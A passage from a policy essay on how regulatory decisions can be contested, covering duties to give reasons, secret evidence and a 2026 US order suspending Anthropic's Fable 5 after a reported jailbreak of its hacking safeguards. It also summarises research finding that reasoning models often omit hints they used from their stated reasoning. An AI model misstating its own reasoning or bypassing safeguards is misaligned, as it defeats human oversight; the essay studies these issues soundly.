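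This is a good reply when people can challenge the political choice itself, but it fails if they can dispute only the technical details. A borrower who can question the Bank's forecasts but has no way to argue that the inflation target is too low is still shut out of the decision that matters most to her. Four questions help to tell the two situations apart.

1. Does the body admit that it chose between defensible options, and say who loses from its choice?
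2. Can people outside it reopen that choice, including the aim that politicians gave it?
3. Is it clear which parts of the decision politicians made, so that they cannot steer the body and then disown the result?
4. Can objectors organise, and get information that the body does not control?

The Bank does fairly well on these questions. The chancellor sets its inflation target publicly, the Bank publishes how each member of its committee voted, and many outside economists criticise it. It is weaker on the second question, because people who dislike the target have to persuade the government to change it. Politicians who say that global competition leaves them no choice fail the first question, and because they deny that there is anything to contest, the other questions hardly arise.

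The same questions apply to AI companies that ask the public to help govern their products. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that nearly everyone says AI should serve the public interest, but that this agreement hides deep disagreement about what the public interest requires. Meta has tried citizens' assemblies, and Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" that guides its Claude models. Cohen and Suzor do not dismiss such experiments, but they warn that companies usually decide which questions to ask and whether to follow the answers. Consultations tend to be quick and narrow, and to come after a company has decided what to build. Drawing on Mouffe, they add that a consensus reached this way can hide that some people were left out. They cite Urbinati on attempts to depoliticise opposition.

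A consultation of this kind does badly on the second question, since participants can influence some of the company's rules but cannot reopen its decision to develop the system. It may also do badly on the fourth if participants depend on the company for information. Cohen and Suzor's remedy is close to Pettit's. They want affected groups to be able to organise, power to be divided so that the company does not judge complaints against itself, and the public to have independent sources of information. They also accept that some decisions, and some systems, should be more open to challenge than others.

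Whether the companies are depoliticising AI depends on what would happen without their consultations. In Hay's terms, a company that asks the public to vote on rules it used to write alone slightly politicises the matter by moving it out of the private sphere. But if the consultation persuades legislators that they no longer need to regulate the company, it depoliticises the matter.

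## What a duty to give reasons adds

Anyone who wants to contest a regulator's decision has to know why the regulator made it. Suppose the AI board in the halt order example told the company only that its training run was too dangerous. The company would have to guess whether the board feared a biological weapon, theft of the model or a flaw in the company's safety report. Whatever the company argued, the board could reply that it had something else in mind. A duty to give reasons prevents this by legally requiring the regulator to state the grounds for its decision so that others can examine and challenge them.

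Once the board has stated its grounds, it has to defend those grounds and not better ones it thinks of later. Readers can also see what the board left out, such as the option of letting the run continue under outside supervision. A tribunal can test the board's reasoning without working out for itself how dangerous the model is.

Reasons also matter for later cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. If the board halts one run because the model scored above a certain level on a test of hacking skill, it will have to explain why it later lets a rival's run continue when that model gets the same score.

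### Who the reasons are for

Mashaw's *Reasoned Administration* (2007) compares American and European law on the duty to give reasons. Mashaw notes that officials readily explain themselves to superiors, legislators and judges, who can make trouble for them. They have less need to explain themselves to the people they regulate, so the law may have to require it. The person affected, a court and the general public each need reasons for a different purpose.

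A duty to give reasons helps the person affected by a decision judge whether to challenge it. In the 1980s, French authorities refused to recognise the diploma of Georges Heylens, a Belgian football coach working in France, and did not tell him why. The European Court of Justice held in 1987 that someone in his position must be able to decide, "with full knowledge of the relevant facts", whether going to court is worthwhile.

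A court reviewing a decision needs to know the reasons for it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a decision to route a motorway through a park in Memphis. The transport secretary had given no reasons at the time, and no statute required him to. The government offered sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit, but the Court would not rely on explanations produced after the decision. It told the trial court to find out how the secretary had decided, if necessary by having him testify. Mashaw draws the lesson that officials who want to avoid testifying should record their reasons when they make a decision.

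Even if nobody can sue, the public needs to know a body's reasons in order to judge its policy and press politicians to change it. A statement of reasons that satisfies a court may be useless to the public if it runs to hundreds of pages. If a body withholds its reasons on security grounds, a judge may still be able to see them when the public and the person affected cannot.

### Notice and comment, Chenery and Article 296

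Under the main American statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish its proposal, let people comment, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. This procedure is known as notice and comment. In 1968 a federal appeals court warned agencies not to read "concise" too literally. It did not expect them to discuss every point raised, but it expected them to show which major policy issues had come up and why they had responded as they did. This gives commenters some power, because an agency that ignores a serious objection risks losing in court.

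The rule that courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave comes from two Supreme Court decisions in the same dispute, *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust. In 1943 the Court held that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the refusal on grounds the Commission had not given. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time based on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

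*Chenery* shows that a successful challenge may achieve little for the challenger. The managers proved that the Commission's reasoning was wrong and still lost their profits. But the Commission had to state a policy it was willing to defend, which other companies could then plan around or contest.

European Union law requires reasons more broadly. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, including general regulations, and to refer to any proposals or opinions that the treaties require. Mendes, a scholar of EU law, traces the duty to the High Authority, which ran the coal and steel community from which the EU grew. She argues that the duty's role is to guide what the institutions do and help the public understand it. This fits with a point Mashaw finds telling, that the institutions must give reasons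 for general acts even though few individuals can challenge them directly in court.

The EU has only a partial counterpart to notice and comment. Harlow and Rawlings (2022), in *National Administrative Procedures in a European Context*, point to the European Commission's treaty duty to consult "parties concerned", which comes close to a legal right but covers only law-making at EU level. EU courts judge reasons by a standard much like the American one. The institution must show how it resolved the main issues of fact and law, but need not discuss every point.

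### The airbag case

The best-known American case on the duty is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit devices that would protect people automatically in a crash. They could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which attach to the door and close around the passenger. The rule would apply to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency responsible, estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

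In 1981, under a new president, the agency rescinded the rule. It had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but they now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and people who detached them might never reconnect them. The agency said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use and was unwilling to impose costs of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit.

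If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags instead, which it still believed worked. Yet the Court found that "not one sentence" of the agency's explanation discussed an airbags-only rule. The carmakers' lawyers suggested reasons for rejecting such a rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Court applied *Chenery* and refused to consider these reasons because they were not the agency's own. All nine justices agreed on this point.

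The justices split five to four on the belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but those cars would not start unless the belt was fastened, and their buyers were not typical drivers. The majority left it to the agency to decide how much the surveys proved, but objected that the agency had overlooked inertia. An automatic belt keeps working once someone reconnects it, so drivers who wore belts only sometimes might wear them on every trip. The agency had also failed to properly explain why it rejected belts that could not be detached but could be loosened enough for a passenger to climb out.

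The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering anyone to install airbags, and the agency could have rescinded the rule again with a better explanation. Instead the department adopted a new requirement, which it phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a later Justice Department brief. The new rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

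Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on the seatbelt issue, thought the agency had explained itself well enough, and that a change of government is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. He was right that elections should affect regulation. But *State Farm* still allows a new government to change a policy as long as its officials explain the change, and the explanation gives voters a better idea of what they have chosen.

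The case also matters for people who want more regulation, because the insurance companies that brought the challenge wanted the safety rule to stay. They could sue because the agency had revoked an existing rule, which the Court distinguished from refusing to make one. Mashaw notes that the asymmetry Walters described extends to reasons, since people who ask an agency to act against somebody else generally have no right to an explanation. An AI board under similar rules might have to explain why it lifted a halt order, but not why it failed to issue one.

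### What Loper Bright changed

The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) addressed the different question of who decides what a statute means. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, courts had to accept an agency's permissible interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even when the judges would have read the statute differently. Fishing companies challenged a rule from the National Marine Fisheries Service, and six justices used the case to overrule *Chevron*. They held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves.

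| What the challenger disputes | Under *Chevron* | After *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of an ambiguous statute | The court accepts a permissible reading by the agency | The court decides, and may give the agency's view respect but not deference |
| A policy choice within the agency's powers | The court asks whether the agency reasoned adequately, as in *State Farm* | No change |
| The agency's findings of fact | The court reviews them deferentially | No change |

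Congress can still give an agency discretion. One of the Court's examples is a law under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "substantial safety hazard". A court would check that Congress had granted this power and that the Commission had stayed within it and reasoned properly. The Court also left in place earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*.

The ruling helped challengers because courts no longer have to prefer an agency's reading of its own powers. But legal disputes can involve a good deal of science. Justice Kagan's dissent gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the statute on biological medicines. An American law on AI would raise similar questions, such as whether "developing" a model includes adapting one that another company has released. A judge would now settle the word's meaning unless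 Congress gave the regulator the power to define it.

In 1992, Seidenfeld proposed that courts stop distinguishing sharply between an agency's legal interpretations and its policy decisions, and ask whether the agency had justified each persuasively. *Loper Bright* instead sharpens the distinction, so a good explanation may now be enough for a court to uphold an agency's policy, but not its reading of the law.

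### Mashaw's democratic argument

Courts usually treat giving reasons as a means to something else, such as a fair hearing or effective judicial review. Mashaw thinks it matters in itself, because subjecting people to power without explanation treats them as objects of the law rather than as citizens who can think about it and answer back.

Mashaw builds a democratic argument on this. Voters choose legislators and presidents, but statutes leave officials so much discretion that nobody can realistically describe each decision as the will of the voters. People accept officials' authority mainly because officials are supposed to use specialised knowledge, and their explanations are the only evidence that they have used it. In a democracy, which treats each person as an end and not merely a means, citizens can accept a decision they disagree with as legitimate if officials can explain it as a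 plausible way of serving shared purposes. Mashaw concludes that unelected officials have democratic authority only if it is based on public reason.

A critic could choose the second option, and Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* comes close to doing so. Publishing reasons would not satisfy someone who thinks voters, not experts, should choose between defensible policies.

Republicans also worry about control. Pettit's imagined committee justifies every decision with public reasons, so its subjects receive the respect that Mashaw describes, but they still have no control over it. Mashaw relies partly on courts to address this, but he thinks they cannot enforce every right to reasons without taking over the work of officials, so he also looks to ombudsmen, auditors and codes of conduct. His duty to give reasons therefore applies more widely than Pettit's right to contest decisions,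 but it is often enforced less strongly. In its summary of his later book, *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, the publisher claims that reasoned administration is truer to democratic values than law-making by legislatures. That seems too strong, because voters can remove legislators, even if legislators explain themselves badly.

Sunstein and Vermeule defend American agencies on more modest grounds. Their article *The Morality of Administrative Law* (2018) borrows from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who argued that a ruler fails to make law at all if his rules are secret, retroactive, contradictory or constantly changing, or if officials ignore them. Sunstein and Vermeule find similar principles in the doctrines that courts apply to agencies, such as the requirement that an agency follow its own rules. In their book *Law and Leviathan* (2020), as Levin explains in a review,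 they hope these principles can act as "surrogate safeguards" in place of the drastic limits on agencies that some critics want. In another review, Meakin (2021) describes the approach as a second-best compromise that neither supporters nor critics of agencies would have chosen.

Law & Liberty's *Leviathan's Apologists* objects that Fuller was writing about legislation and so did not address neutral judges or the separation of powers, both of which matter when one agency makes rules and also decides cases. The criticism is fair if Fuller's principles are used alone, but other legal rules can supply what they lack. The bigger limitation for the democratic complaint is that an unelected junta could publish clear rules and keep to them. Sunstein and Vermeule also have reservations about the doctrines they describe, including doubts about whether judges should enforce them.

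### Rationalisations and unelected judges

Officials may decide for one reason and publish another, and American courts rarely investigate whether they have. Under a 1941 precedent, once an agency has given its reasons at the time of the decision, judges do not inquire into officials' actual reasons without strong evidence of bad faith.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the commerce secretary had given a contrived reason for his plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question for months and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The government dropped the question after the ruling. The challengers succeeded partly because they had obtained documents that litigants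 do not usually see.

Insincere reasons can still restrain the officials who give them. An official who wants to help a friend's company has to find a public justification, and may later have to apply it to the friend's competitors. If no justification will survive scrutiny, the official's motive makes no difference to the outcome. Pettit can accept this, because he cares more about whether people control what officials do than about whether officials are sincere. But when several options are defensible, an official can choose one for a private reason and defend it with a public one. A duty to give reasons does little to prevent this, so rules on conflicts of interest and on who appoints the officials still matter.

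The judges who test an agency's reasons are also unelected. Courts that demand an explanation but leave the choice to the agency take less power than courts that choose a policy themselves. But Mashaw observes that judges can impose their own view of what is reasonable by demanding more and more explanation, while appearing to check only procedure. The Court's split over automatic seat belts in *State Farm* shows how small the difference between the two can be. Five justices thought the agency had neglected an important point about drivers' habits, and four thought it had made a reasonable judgment about uncertain evidence. Judges publish their reasons too, and legislators can change a statute that a court has interpreted badly. An international tribunal would have no legislature above it to do this.

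### Whether review delays rules

Agencies that expect a lawsuit may spend years preparing for it. In *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that the 58 significant standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Individual standards took from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the strict review that courts apply to these standards, but also changing priorities and other procedural requirements, so the figures do not show how much of the delay was due to the courts.

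Broader studies are more reassuring. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) found that federal agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly between 1983 and 2006. Procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up at first, although this effect weakened and could reverse the longer a proposal went unfinished. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) looked at rules that the federal appeals court in Washington had sent back for inadequate reasoning between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies eventually achieved their aims in about 80 per cent of cases.

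These studies can miss rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court. Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that this happened at the highway safety agency. After losing several cases, it made fewer new safety rules and concentrated on recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend legally but did less for safety.

Delay also helps some people more than others. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state borders. The plan covered 23 states, but lower courts had blocked related decisions for about half of them. Five justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to explain why the same limits would make sense for the remaining states. Four thought the objection too weak to justify stopping the plan. While the case continued, the suspension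 benefited the polluters and left people downwind exposed to the pollution. An AI regulator facing an urgent danger would need power to issue a temporary order with brief reasons, followed quickly by a full explanation and review.

### Whether reasons make people accept decisions

Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues tested this in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). Participants read fictional accounts of representatives making a decision in a school, which varied in how much of the process was open and whether the representatives justified the result. People were more willing to accept the procedure when decision-makers who had met in private carefully explained their decision afterwards. Opening the meeting increased acceptance more than this only if participants saw something close to ideal deliberation.

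The result is encouraging for expert bodies, many of which cannot hold all their discussions in public. But readers had nothing at stake in a fictional decision at a school, and the effect may be smaller for someone whose business has just lost its licence. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), another experiment by de Fine Licht, found that transparency had a less positive effect when decisions traded money against people's lives or well-being, as many decisions about dangerous AI systems would.

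Acceptance is also poor evidence that people control a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people in China saw policies as more legitimate when they had a formal legal basis. This was true even when the policy was online censorship and the law offered neither protection of rights nor independent courts. If legal form alone can make censorship more acceptable, a well-written explanation might do the same for a bad decision by experts.

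Many people could not judge such an explanation, because an agency can publish its statistical models and still be understood only by specialists. The airbag case suggests that this is a problem for only some of the reasons an agency gives. Anyone could see that the agency had not considered requiring airbags even though it thought they worked. But very few people could tell whether surveys of unusual drivers applied to everyone else, and the Court left that question to the agency. On technical questions like this, the public depends on rival experts, whom companies can afford more easily than most citizens can. A body can at least separate its value judgments from its technical findings, so that people who cannot check a risk estimate can still dispute how much risk is acceptable.

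### Reasons for decisions by AI systems

Abiri proposes applying similar duties to AI systems that affect what people can say, learn or obtain, whether a company or a government runs them. He argues that a system can perform well and still lack legitimacy, which he defines as the belief of the people subject to it that those in charge exercise their power rightfully. His proposals include:

- a rulebook in plain language that sets out the system's purposes, the factors that matter and what it will not do,
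- a public log of changes, with advance notice of important ones,
- a short statement of reasons when a major update alters the balance between competing aims,
- a way for people to petition for a change in the rules, with a duty on the body responsible to respond,
- an impartial second look at contested decisions, with published deadlines and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual result.

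Some of these have obvious precedents in administrative law. The change log and statement of reasons would make the people in charge of an AI system explain why they had changed course, as *State Farm* did for the seat-belt rule. Abiri also wants summaries for ordinary readers and fuller documents for researchers and watchdogs, which would partly answer the objection about technical reasons.

The *Chenery* rule is harder to apply, because an AI system that refuses someone a benefit can produce a fluent explanation that may not describe how it reached the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by putting hints in questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a court that rejects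 explanations produced after the event should be wary of a machine's account of its own reasoning. Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be impossible, and would then rely on published principles for the whole system. This is a sensible substitute, because outsiders can test whether a system follows a published rule by giving it many similar cases.

Abiri warns that companies could use such measures for "legitimacy-washing", publishing rules that do not constrain them and holding consultations that change nothing. The risk is greater because he defines legitimacy by what people believe, and a company may find it cheaper to change people's beliefs than its system. To guard against this, whoever carries out the second look would need access to the system itself and the power to make the company change its rules.

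## Contesting decisions whose reasons are secret

A duty to give reasons is hard to meet when the reasons are dangerous to publish. Suppose a regulator blocks the sale of an AI model because testers found that it can explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily. People who want to contest the decision need to know what the testers found. Publishing all the findings may teach someone to make the pathogen, but if the regulator publishes nothing, everyone has to take its word, and it fails Pettit's transparency condition.

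Hazard information is what a body withholds because publishing it could help someone cause serious harm. Biologists faced this problem before AI developers did. In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity considered two studies in which researchers had altered a bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets. The board recommended that journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Three months later, after the researchers revised their papers, the board changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full. The board may have overestimated the danger at first, but it usefully distinguished a finding from the methods needed to reproduce it.

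### What a body may fairly withhold

Instructions for causing harm, such as steps for making a pathogen or getting around a model's safeguards, are the dangerous part of a regulator's file. The standard the regulator applied is usually safe to disclose. For example, a rule barring companies from selling models that give untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon does not help anyone build one. The regulator can also disclose how likely and severe it thinks the harm would be, and whether it considered a milder measure, such as limiting the model to vetted customers.

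People are most likely to want to contest the parts of a regulator's reasons that are harmless to disclose. Few people can judge whether a hacking technique works, but anyone can ask why the regulator stopped one company's product and left a similar one on sale.

The separation is imperfect. Announcing that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards encourages others to look for the bypass, and a detailed account of a model's abilities helps thieves judge whether the model is worth stealing. A company that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. Schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam paper secret, and a regulator could likewise publish the level of capability it will not allow without publishing its tests.

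Whether secrecy is justified also depends on whom the body is keeping the information from. A developer already has the model and needs the details of a flaw to repair it, so the danger of disclosing those details is rarely a good reason to withhold them from the developer. It is a much better reason to withhold them from customers and the public. Intelligence is different, because a report from a spy abroad may be unsafe to share even with the developer. When officials say only "national security", people cannot tell which kind of secret the officials are protecting.

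### The American directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards that limited its help with hacking. Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, went only to selected organisations. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals anywhere, including its own staff, use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

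Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other applies where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm considers both uses novel. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and nobody had used the military intelligence rule to restrict foreigners everywhere.

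According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials described their evidence only orally. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, so its contents can be checked independently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

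Anthropic disputed both the facts and the standard for a recall. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known software flaws that other companies' public models could also find. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so treating one such weakness as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

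David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In the post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces, Sacks presents this as what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government. A senior official similarly accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company replied in the same article that officials had given Anthropic no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

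An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the government ran its own tests and that Lutnick intended the models to go offline. The most public account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee. He said that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models, and confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Anthropic's customers could not learn from his answers how great the risk was.

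An official did give something like a standard, but to a reporter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the official as saying that rival models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Nobody could use that information to attack a computer, so Lutnick could have put it in his letter. Anthropic would then have known it had to show that people who got round Fable's safeguards still could not do what Mythos could.

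Officials may also have had a reason they did not give the company. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about Fable. If the suspicion was real, it would explain why officials chose the military intelligence power and would justify more secrecy than a software flaw does, but it would also mean that Anthropic had been responding to the wrong concern.

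Four members of the House, two from each party, noticed how little of this needed to be secret. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick what standard and evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models in the same way, what would persuade it to lift the order and who would decide. They did not ask how to bypass anything and offered to hear classified material in private.

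Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's earlier changes inadequate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but outsiders cannot tell without the test results.

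Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, so it had a side in the dispute, but it quotes the letter's reservation directly.

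The export control statute exempts the department's decisions, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on procedure and judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not ask a court to test the department's reasoning, as the insurers did in the airbag case. A challenger could still argue that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory powers or violated the constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that he had exceeded those powers. It dropped the case once the models returned, apparently before any judge had ruled. Export regulations also allow appeals against some decisions to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but he could hardly be impartial about an order his own superior had signed.

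None of this proves that the order was wrong. Officials who thought that a powerful hacking tool had become available to the public had reason to act within hours and explain later. They failed in the next two and a half weeks, when they could have published a standard and a summary of the risk but did not. Lutnick is a politician whom an elected president can dismiss, not a member of an independent board, so the "chain of dependence" that Chief Justice Roberts values was complete. Anthropic's customers still had no way to find out why they had lost the model.

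### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Courts have dealt with secret evidence more often in terrorism cases. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. The European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure against him in 2008, because he could not answer the case and no court could properly review it. The European Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, invited Kadi's comments and kept his assets frozen. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour again.

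In the second judgment the court explained what judges should do when an authority pleads secrecy. The authority has to show that at least one of its reasons has a sound factual basis. If it says it cannot safely show the evidence to the person affected, the judges examine the evidence themselves, decide whether the secrecy is justified, and consider whether the person could be given a summary instead. If the authority withholds the evidence from the judges too, they rule only on what the person has seen. In Kadi's case, the EU had little to produce beyond the UN's summary. The court found some of the allegations too vague to answer, and the rest unsupported once Kadi had replied to them in detail.

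This rule gives officials a strong incentive to disclose evidence, because anything they hide from the judges cannot help their case. But the court could annul only the EU's measure against Kadi, not his UN listing.

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009, partly in response to such cases. This official gathers information from governments, interviews the person seeking removal from the list, and reports to the committee. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee opposes it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi came off the UN list through this procedure in October 2012.

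A petitioner gets an independent person who can ask governments difficult questions and whose advice is hard to overrule. But the petitioner does not see the full report, governments can refuse to share their intelligence, and the Security Council makes the final decision. The European court held in 2013 that the procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection.

### Special advocates and the disclosure minimum

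In Britain, a special advocate with security clearance reads the secret evidence and argues for the challenger in hearings that the challenger cannot attend. After reading the evidence, the advocate normally cannot discuss the case with the challenger without permission. The file might contain an informer's claim that the challenger was at a certain meeting in March. The advocate cannot ask him about it, and so may never learn that he was in hospital that day.

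In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a control order, which restricted a suspected terrorist's movements and contacts without a criminal trial. Nine judges ruled that AF had to know enough about the allegations to instruct his advocate effectively, even if the sources and much of the detail stayed secret. General assertions were not enough when the case depended mainly on evidence withheld from him. The government could still protect its secrets by giving up the order, as it did in AF's case.

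In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to extend this minimum to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and claimed discrimination, partly because his liberty was not at stake. A company that could not sell its model would probably be closer to Tariq's position than to AF's. Special advocates have complained that they struggle to get independent experts to examine closed evidence, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute about what an AI model can do.

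### Secret risks to the people nearby

AF and Kadi wanted authorities to stop restricting them. Residents who think an authority is exposing them to danger have had less success contesting its decisions.

In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a peace group challenged the US Navy's new weapons stores on Oahu. The law required an environmental impact statement if the Navy proposed to keep nuclear weapons there, but the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Navy might have to write a statement for its own use without publishing it, and that whether it had complied was "beyond judicial scrutiny". This duty may have made officials think about an accident, but it gave people on the island no control over those officials.

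San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group based near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, got further. When the plant's owner wanted to store used fuel on the site, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the stored fuel, partly because it considered a public process unsuitable for sensitive information. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that secrecy might change how the Commission informed the public but did not excuse it from considering such attacks.

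The Commission then published an assessment but withheld the attack scenarios. It estimated that even a severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem, the annual limit for an American nuclear worker. This came close to disclosing the degree of risk while keeping the method of harm secret. But the group suspected that the Commission had left out worse attacks, and could not check which ones or why. It asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see the evidence. The Commission refused, and the appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. Yet around 1980, in a dispute over the same plant's security plan, the Commission's appeal board had let the group's representatives examine a version of the plan under a promise of secrecy.

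### Which devices preserve the most contestation

The devices in these cases can work together, but they are not equally valuable to a challenger. The table puts the most valuable first.

| Device | What it makes possible | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Anyone can dispute the standard in advance and object when the body departs from it | The secret evidence that a particular case meets it |
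| Summary of the grounds | The person affected can answer the allegations and offer contrary evidence | Details and sources that the summary omits |
| Cleared advocate | Someone on the challenger's side can attack the secret evidence | A free discussion of that evidence with the advocate |
| Cleared reviewer | An independent person can check that the evidence supports the decision | Any assurance that the reviewer hears the best case against it |
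| Delayed release | Everybody can eventually judge the body's work | A change to the decision while it still matters |

A published standard ranks above a summary because it helps people whom an order does not name, including customers and rival companies. According to Spencer Fane, the June executive order on AI instead told officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models the order covers. Secret test questions are defensible, but developers and the public need to know what level of capability the tests are meant to detect.

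The order of the next two is more debatable. A cleared scientist might help more than a vague summary if the user could not follow the evidence anyway. But a developer knows its own model better than any advocate could, so even a short summary would let it give a useful answer.

Releasing the secret reasons after a delay does little to help the original challenger, but it lets people check whether the advocates and reviewers did their job. This works well for software flaws, whose details often become harmless once the developer has repaired them, but a recipe for a pathogen may never be safe to release.

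### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the proposal as giving evaluators access like an employee's. They could examine a model before its release without having to rely on the company's own summary of its tests.

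An independent evaluator with full access inside Anthropic could have been very useful in June. Customers had to choose whether to believe a company that wanted its product back on sale or officials who would not publish their tests. The evaluator might have told them whether the bypass gave people Mythos's abilities, without revealing how the bypass worked.

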